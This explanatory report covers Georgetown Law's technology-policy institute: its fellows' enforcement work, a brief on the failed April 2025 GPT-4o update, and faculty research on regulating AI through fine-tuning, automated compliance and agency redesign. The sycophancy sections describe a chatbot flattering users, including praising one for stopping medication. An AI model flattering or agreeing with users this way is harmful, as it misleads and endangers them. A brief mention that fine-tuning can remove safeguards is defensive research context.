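The final meeting took place six weeks after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Hague, Roisman and colleagues (2025) report that participants expected AI policy under Trump to resemble Joe Biden's "in substance, if not in terminology," particularly in the details of implementation. They were partly right. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025, but that April the White House budget office told agencies to keep their chief AI officers and their public lists of AI uses.

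The reports are limited as evidence because readers cannot tell whether a call for more money came from an independent expert, an agency that would receive the money or a company that would sell to that agency. The recommendations are also the participants' own, and Hague and colleagues noted in the hiring report that the three centres did not necessarily endorse them. The closing public webinar had speakers from CSET, CDT and Amazon Web Services, which sells computing services to the government.

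### The former federal officials

Participants in the hiring roundtable had praised the U.S. Digital Service, a White House team of technologists, as a good way to bring AI workers into government. Within months, the Trump administration had turned it into the Department of Government Efficiency and was cutting the federal workforce. In June 2025 Georgetown and the Federation of American Scientists offered fellowships to nine people who had recently left federal jobs, with money from the Knight Foundation. Three of them went to the Institute, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Georgetown University Tech & Society and Federation of American Scientists Launch Fellowships* (2025):

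- Erie Meyer had been chief technologist of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and earlier of the FTC.
- Stephanie Nguyen had been chief technologist of the FTC, where she set up its Office of Technology and led studies of AI partnerships and of "surveillance pricing," the use of personal data to set individual prices.
- Stephanie Weiner, a lawyer, had been chief counsel of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications.

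Weiner wrote mostly about broadband. Meyer and Nguyen produced the Institute's most practical work on AI and consumer harm, much of it for state attorneys general. In July 2025 they and two former Justice Department technologists published a guide to using technical experts in an investigation, from drafting a subpoena to designing a remedy. They then published a collection of past penalties and court orders, such as bans on a technology and requirements to delete data, with wording that other enforcers could reuse. In September they examined Delta Air Lines, which denied using personal data to set fares despite evidence that its AI pricing system could do so.

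Their longest-running subject was sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a failed update that April to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off," but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users in trials liked it. ChatGPT then praised a user for stopping their medication, among other things. OpenAI withdrew the update after four days.

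The brief draws on press reports, published research and OpenAI's own statements. It is most convincing on the training change and the missing test, because OpenAI admitted both. Meyer, Nguyen and their co-authors also pointed to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and shorter safety testing, which may have contributed, but the brief does not show that they did. An investigator would probably get more use from its open questions about who approved the release, what the company knew beforehand, and how it told affected users.

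After a follow-up in August on the harms, Meyer and Nguyen proposed remedies in November with Samuel Levine, the former head of consumer protection at the FTC. Georgetown Law (2025) published their list of 17 measures. The strictest was to recall a chatbot if its maker could not stop dangerous flattery. Others would end the sale or other commercial use of children's data, tie executives' pay to safety, require independent audits and notify users who had received harmful answers. The three doubted that companies would adopt these measures voluntarily, since many would cost them revenue. They did not estimate the costs or rank the measures by likely effect.

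The fellowship was probably short. Lynn Overmann, who helped set it up, told Nextgov there was money for only one round. By December 2025 the Institute was calling Nguyen an "affiliate fellow," and Georgetown Law's list of publications has nothing new from her, Meyer or Weiner between January and June 2026.

The Institute had hosted former officials before, including Gigi Sohn, whose fellowship dealt with open and affordable communications networks. In 2023–24 its Judicial Innovation Fellowship also placed technologists and designers in state courts in Kansas, Tennessee and Utah for a year to improve court data and services.

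### The attorneys general network and the AI Governance Series

Meyer and Nguyen's work fits the purpose of an older project, the Attorney General Technology Education Network. The network was meant to help state attorneys general with technical questions by connecting them to Georgetown's professors and outside experts. The aim is sensible because few attorneys general can employ many technologists. But Georgetown Law's *Attorney General Technology Education Network* lists no members, meetings or publications, so it is unclear how much the network has done.

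The Institute's working group on global technology law runs the AI Governance Series of online talks with Yale's Information Society Project. The series began in April 2021 and had run to more than a dozen events by mid-2024. Guests included Senator Ron Wyden, the US trade representative Katherine Tai, the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. The latest event Georgetown Law lists, on 9 July 2024, featured Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the EU's AI Act.

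Both programmes are probably dormant. The network has no public record of activity, and the series has had no known event in more than two years. Both were still in the Institute's website menu in December 2025 but had disappeared from Georgetown Law's *Initiatives* list by August 2026. This does not prove that they have ended, because the list also omits the Technology Impact Lab, which was recruiting students for that autumn.

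### Public events with officials

In June 2023, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and Georgetown Law graduate, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, came to the Institute to discuss AI regulation. Roisman asked them which kinds of AI the government should regulate, what standards should apply and who should be in charge. Lieu and Buck introduced a bill that same month to create a national commission on these questions.

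The Institute and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also held a conference called AI on Trial: Liability in the AI Ecosystem. In such an ecosystem, one company may build a model, another may adapt it and a third may sell the finished product, and a court must decide which of them pays when the product hurts someone. Georgetown Law's 2025 brochure mentions the conference but not its date, speakers or conclusions.

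### Is the work nonpartisan?

The Institute describes its training for government staff as "nonpartisan," and Georgetown used the same word for the fellows' research. On its publications page, the Institute says that each piece is solely the work of its authors.

The claim is reasonable for Tech Foundations. The 2024 speakers came from government agencies, universities, advocacy groups, a union, the film industry and Meta. The speakers with congressional experience have leaned Democratic. In 2023 they included a former chief of staff to a Democratic senator and a lawyer for the Democratic minority on a House committee, and in 2024 a lawyer for another Democratic senator. But another House committee lawyer who spoke in 2023 had worked for a Republican governor, and David Redl, who ran a Commerce Department agency in the first Trump administration, gave the 2025 keynote on why lasting technology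 policy needs support from both parties.

The fellows Meyer, Nguyen and Weiner all held government posts under Biden, partly because the programme recruited people who left the government as Trump took office. Meyer had advised Lina Khan, the FTC chair known for confronting large technology companies, and Nguyen wrote a law review article with Khan and Levine in 2025. The fellows' publications do not support a party, but they consistently favour strong enforcement and rarely argue for lighter regulation.

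On chatbots, this position has support from both parties. Forty-four attorneys general had written to AI companies about harm to children before the November brief appeared. The funding does not suggest a party allegiance either, since the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the roundtables, and the Knight Foundation, which paid for the fellowships, are private charities. But foundations choose which subjects to fund, and the Knight money went to a programme whose stated aims included stronger antitrust enforcement.

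### Evidence of influence

No bill, federal rule or enforcement action appears to credit the Institute's AI work. The closest link to a legislature is Nguyen's written testimony from November 2025 on House Bill 1942, apparently a state bill on surveillance pricing. The testimony gave her a chance to persuade lawmakers, but it isn't evidence that they changed the bill.

*POLITICO Morning Tech* covered the fellows' 17 measures on the day they came out, according to Georgetown Law's *Reducing AI Sycophancy Risk* (2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, thanked Nguyen for reviewing its report on enforcement by state attorneys general (EPIC, 2025).

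In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent AI companies a letter asking them to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. Inside Investigator reported that the attorneys general defined a sycophantic answer as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval," especially through "overly flattering or agreeable responses." Meyer, Nguyen and their co-authors had combined the same two phrases in their July brief. But they were quoting earlier sources, including OpenAI's explanation of the failed update, and the attorneys general could have found the phrases there. The brief may have helped to shape the letter, but the shared wording does not prove it.

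## Research on how AI should be governed

The Institute takes no single position on AI regulation. Its professors publish under their own names, and some of their arguments support different approaches. Two of the faculty co-directors, Paul Ohm and Julie Cohen, have written about the subject at length. Ohm mostly asks what the law can do with AI as it is now, and Cohen asks why the agencies that should regulate technology companies are so weak.

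Ohm studied computer science and worked as a programmer before he became a lawyer. He made his name with *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), an article on the failure of anonymisation. Companies and governments had assumed that they could safely release personal data once they had removed people's names. Ohm collected cases in which researchers had identified people from such data, and argued that privacy law should stop relying on the assumption. He has since been a senior policy adviser at the FTC and has testified before Congress. In his articles on AI, he similarly explains a technology to lawyers and then argues that it undermines something they take for granted.

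### Where to change a model

Lawyers worried about biased AI used to focus on the training data, on the principle of "garbage in, garbage out." In *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*, Ohm (2024) argued that this approach was often the most expensive option for the new generative models and might also be the least effective. He described four points at which people can shape what a model does.

In pretraining, engineers run an enormous amount of text or images through a neural network, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, as it learns. The resulting base model writes fluently, but it cannot yet hold a conversation and will readily produce racist text or instructions for making weapons.

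Fine-tuning is any training after that. Engineers may show the model examples of good answers, or ask people to rate its answers and train it towards the ones the raters prefer. In-context learning happens when a user adds instructions or a few worked examples to the prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends with the session. Filtering uses separate software to stop dangerous questions from reaching the model or dangerous answers from reaching the user.

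| Method | Cost in 2024 | Who can use it | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, or more | The richest companies and countries | Stays in the weights |
| Fine-tuning | From a few dollars to millions | Anyone with access to a model, some data and some skill | Stays in the weights, but others can fine-tune again |
| In-context learning | Almost nothing | Any user | One session |
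| Filtering | Varies widely | Whoever runs the system | Until someone removes the filter |

The difference in cost between fine-tuning and pretraining is central to Ohm's argument. OpenAI charged $0.008 per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fine-tune GPT-3.5, so training it on 10,000 sentences of 100 tokens each would have cost about $8. Pretraining GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning is cheap because the model already represents language in detail and needs few new examples. In one study that Ohm cites, researchers made a model's answers noticeably less harmful with 80 handwritten questions and answers.

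Ohm concluded that law should usually target fine-tuning. If a model defames someone, a judge can order a narrow change, and engineers can test the result and try again if it fails. Repeating a $100 million training run to make that change would be too expensive. A filter could block the person's name more reliably, but anyone who obtained the model could run it without the filter.

His main case study is bias. Google once tried to clean a huge archive of web pages before pretraining by deleting every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. The list was originally made to prevent offensive search suggestions on a stock photo website. The filter disproportionately removed pages about LGBTQ topics, and may not have removed much prejudice, since people can express it without swearing.

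The alternative is to leave most of the data in and correct the model afterwards. Ohm cited experiments by Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky, who found that fine-tuning could remove bias inherited from pretraining with little or no loss of accuracy. Other research suggested that a model that has seen biased material is easier to correct because engineers have a clearer target. But Ohm also reported that models pretrained to avoid bias did better on some standard tests than models fine-tuned to avoid it. He thought it was too early to say which approach was best and expected the answer to be a combination. His case study therefore supports a more modest claim than his general advice that law could be "relatively hands-off" about pretraining.

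Ohm acknowledged that fine-tuning has other limits. It cannot help an author who objects to any use of their book in pretraining. It can also have side effects. For example, a model trained to stop defaming someone might get worse at mathematics.

Parts of the article are now out of date. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a base model by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which raised its score on a difficult American mathematics competition from about 16 to 71 per cent. This was fine-tuning by Ohm's definition, but it built general ability, which he had treated as the purpose of pretraining. "Fine-tuning" now covers both an $8 adjustment and some of the most important training that AI companies do, so a law regulating it would have to specify which kind it covered.

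The case for Ohm's advice about pretraining has also weakened, at least for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of small models. This did not measurably harm the models' other abilities, and they resisted extensive fine-tuning on that material. The finding matters most for models that anyone can download, because using fine-tuning to remove a safeguard costs as little as using it to add one.

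Ohm's advice still seems sound for matters such as tone, politeness and defamation. For example, the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users went wrong during fine-tuning, and OpenAI could quickly reverse it.

### Will obeying the law become almost free?

Companies often object to new regulation because complying with it is expensive. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) predicted that this objection would soon disappear because AI would do the work, and wrote that "Regulatory compliance is now basically free." He compared compliance to simpler legal work, such as reading rules, assessing risks, summarising documents and writing reports, all of which language models can do.

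Ohm uses "compliance burden" narrowly, to mean the paperwork and the judgement that goes into it. It excludes the cost of changing what a company does. If a law banned facial recognition, for example, he would not count what police forces spent on replacing it.

His main example is the EU's AI Act. The developer of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, must write technical documentation so that regulators can check whether the system complies. With the abilities Ohm describes, a company could automate most of this:

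1. A language model reads the whole Act, which is as long as a novel, and lists what the documentation must contain. Ohm estimates that teams of lawyers would need weeks to understand and organise the Act's requirements.
2. AI agents search the company's code and records for the required facts, including the system's purpose, its design and the steps taken to develop it.
3. The model drafts the documentation, and updates it when the product changes.

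The second step is the most likely to fail. If nobody recorded why the developers chose a particular design, the model cannot recover the reason and may produce a plausible but made-up one. Someone at the company would have to spend time checking the draft.

AI also cannot make up for missing technical standards. The documentation duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like the recruitment software, partly because the standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Ohm accepts that ambiguous rules will be hard to automate, as will rules that require a board to deliberate or a company to consult the public.

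Ohm's other example is a German copyright case. LAION, a non-profit, published a list of the web addresses of billions of images, which AI developers used to find training data. German law allows people to copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights in a "machine-readable" way. Website owners usually do this with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated programs should not visit. The photographer Robert Kneschke relied instead on a website's terms of service, written in ordinary English, which prohibited scraping.

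The Hamburg trial court thought this could be enough. It reasoned that whether a machine can read something depends on the technology available, and that a language model can now find a website's terms and work out whether they forbid scraping. The judges also thought it inconsistent to let developers copy works to build such models without expecting them to use the models to read the owners' objections.

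In Ohm's view, the decision shows how judges will take account of AI's ability to automate compliance. But LAION won under a separate exception for scientific research, so the court's remarks about machine-readable terms did not determine the outcome. In December 2025 a higher court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION, finding that the terms had not been machine-readable with the technology of 2021, when LAION collected the images.

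The trial court's reasoning also suggests a problem for Ohm: making each task easier can lead courts to require more tasks. Once AI had made it easy to read a website's terms, the judges were willing to expect scrapers to read the terms of every site they visited.

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, describe this effect in litigation. Before a trial, each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search made these documents easier to review, but there were also far more of them. Lawyers could pressure opponents by requesting or handing over too many. Among the 200 largest US companies, average spending on big cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues caution that the evidence is too limited to show how much of the increase was due to digitisation.

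The effect should be weaker in regulation, because a company filing a report is not usually trying to exhaust the regulator. But officials have less reason to limit how many reports they request if they know that each one costs almost nothing to produce. Ohm himself warns that cheap compliance could encourage laws too complex for people to understand.

There is a more cautious way to use his prediction. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, a separate research organisation, proposes "automatability triggers." Under such a clause, a law would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. The example is a ban on exporting, without permission, AI models that would greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Companies would need to know whether their models were covered, and at present this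 takes expensive tests by human experts. The ban would therefore begin one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test:

- wrongly flagged or wrongly cleared no more than 1 per cent of models;
- cost no more than $10,000 per model;
- was available to every company on fair terms; and
- produced a summary that people could easily check.

This protects small companies if Ohm's prediction is wrong or early. But as *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* acknowledges, dangerous models could arrive before the test does. The pathogen example is therefore a poor one for promoting the idea, since people could die because of a delay. A trigger would suit a law on routine reporting much better.

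### Why Cohen wants to rebuild the regulators

Cohen (2019), in *Between Truth and Power*, argues that US legal institutions took their modern form in response to the industrial economy, and that the information economy is now changing them again. Cohen also argues that the law helped create the power of technology companies, whereas people often say it has fallen behind technology. The law let these companies treat personal data as a raw material that was free to collect, protected their methods as trade secrets, and shielded platforms from liability for what users posted. Aufderheide (2019), reviewing the book in *Julie E. Cohen, Between Truth and Power*, compared it to Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation*, a classic account of how land and labour became things to buy and sell.

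Cohen's argument implies that assigning a new AI law to an existing agency will not be enough, because the agency itself belongs to the industrial era. The Governance Stack project, which she leads with Ohm and Jones, starts from this premise. "Stack" is a software term for the layers of a system, and the project covers every layer of regulation, from basic principles to staffing.

Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) argue in *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* that slow rulemaking is part of the problem. An online service can change in real time, but government auditors found that the 16 federal rules they studied took about four years each to make, on average. Industry groups can slow the process further by flooding an agency with comments or preparing a lawsuit. The resulting rule may only require companies to "avoid deceiving consumers" and leave them to decide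 what this means in code.

Agencies also have too little insight into what companies do, and their penalties are often too weak. In *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) point out that the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It often settles for a promise to set up a privacy programme, which leaves the product largely unchanged.

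An example shows how the main proposals fit together. Suppose that a social media company tells its managers to increase engagement by 10 per cent, and a team meets the target with an endless feed that children find hard to stop scrolling. Under the project's proposals:

- **The agency could look inside.** It could test the app, obtain the company's records of its experiments, and order it to run new ones.
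- **The company would already have a "diff map."** This is a record of how managers' instructions became code, named after a program that lists the differences between two files.
- **Individuals could be liable.** Investigators would trace who had foreseen the harm and could have prevented it. They could charge executives and managers, and investors who had helped to design an illegal business.
- **The agency could order a redesign.** As in a product recall, the company would first propose its own remedy. If the agency found no acceptable plan, it could take the service off the market.
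- **Rules would be adjustable.** The agency might require a pause after a certain number of posts, then change the number as evidence came in.

*Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving agencies access to AI training data and model weights where they need them. For systems whose mistakes could be disastrous, such as those that manage power grids, a company might have to keep everything needed to reproduce the model exactly. Cohen and her co-authors later also proposed testing before launch, and possibly licensing. They would also let agencies order a company to delete a model, as the FTC did in 2019 with algorithms that Cambridge Analytica had built from Facebook users' data.

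The project published six papers, which Georgetown Law's *Redesigning the Governance Stack Project* calls "pillars":

| Subject | Published | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | January 2024 | Access to companies' technical and internal records; three new federal bodies to support oversight |
| Government technology | By April 2025 | Systems that are transparent and work together; more technical staff |
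| Making rules | April 2025 | Faster, adjustable rules; testing before launch |
| Public participation | By May 2026 | Involving affected people from the start |
| Legitimacy and accountability | May 2026 | Two new offices to oversee agencies' openness and their own use of technology |
| Enforcement | July 2026 | Redesign orders; personal liability; several agencies enforcing the same law |

The administrative law blog *Notice & Comment* called the 2025 paper on rulemaking "ambitious," and the word fits the whole series. Most of the proposals would need new laws from Congress. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues wrote in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (2026) that they were less concerned at this stage with operating costs or challenges under current law. The papers are therefore useful as a long-term plan, but a legislator would still have to work out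 which parts to try first and what they would cost.

In September 2025 Ohm called compliance almost free, but in July 2026 he and his co-authors wrote that accurate diff maps would often be "complicated and expensive" to prepare. AI could presumably help, but the difficult part is finding out who decided what, and much of that may never have been written down.

The more serious objection is that an agency able to act quickly, experiment on companies and remove products from the market could also punish a president's critics. Cohen and her co-authors recognize this risk. They exclude policing and border control from their proposals, and want several agencies to share enforcement so that no single one can ignore or bend the law. These safeguards would be weaker if one president controlled all the federal agencies, so the role the proposals give state attorneys general is especially important.

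The project appears to have finished by August 2026, when Georgetown Law's *The Redesigning the Governance Stack Project* (2026) described it in the past tense and announced a two-day symposium in September to discuss the findings.

### Chander on bias and Vladeck on liability

The proposals for personal liability assume that investigators can trace a system's harm to people's choices. David Vladeck, a Georgetown professor who once ran consumer protection at the FTC, considered what should happen when they cannot. His article *Machines Without Principals* (2014) is largely about driverless cars. A person injured by a product normally has to show that it was defective or that someone was careless. If a car makes its own decision and no one can explain it, the victim may be unable to show either.

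Vladeck proposed strict liability for these unexplained accidents, so the victim would not have to prove a defect or anyone's fault. Unlike the victim, the manufacturer can spread the cost across all its customers. The drawback is that even careful manufacturers would have to pay, which could delay cars that are safer than human drivers.

Anupam Chander, another professor who advises the Institute, is more optimistic about correcting machines in advance. According to Georgetown Law's summary, his paper *The Racist Algorithm?* (2017) argues that algorithms are no more inscrutable or prone to bias than the people they may replace. The danger is that they learn from a world that already discriminates. A lender that trains software on its past decisions may reproduce old prejudice even if it removes race from the data, because details such as an applicant's address can reveal much the same information.

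Chander therefore rejects the idea that software should ignore race and gender. He proposes "algorithmic affirmative action," in which developers take both into account during training and keep checking the results for each group. Checking results is relatively uncontroversial, though Givens and Morris's point about missing disability data applies to it too. Adjusting a system by race is legally riskier in the United States, probably more so since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

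The two approaches suit different kinds of harm. Bias appears as a pattern across thousands of decisions, so a developer can look for it before anyone uses the system. A single unexplained crash may come without warning, and afterward the main question is who should pay.
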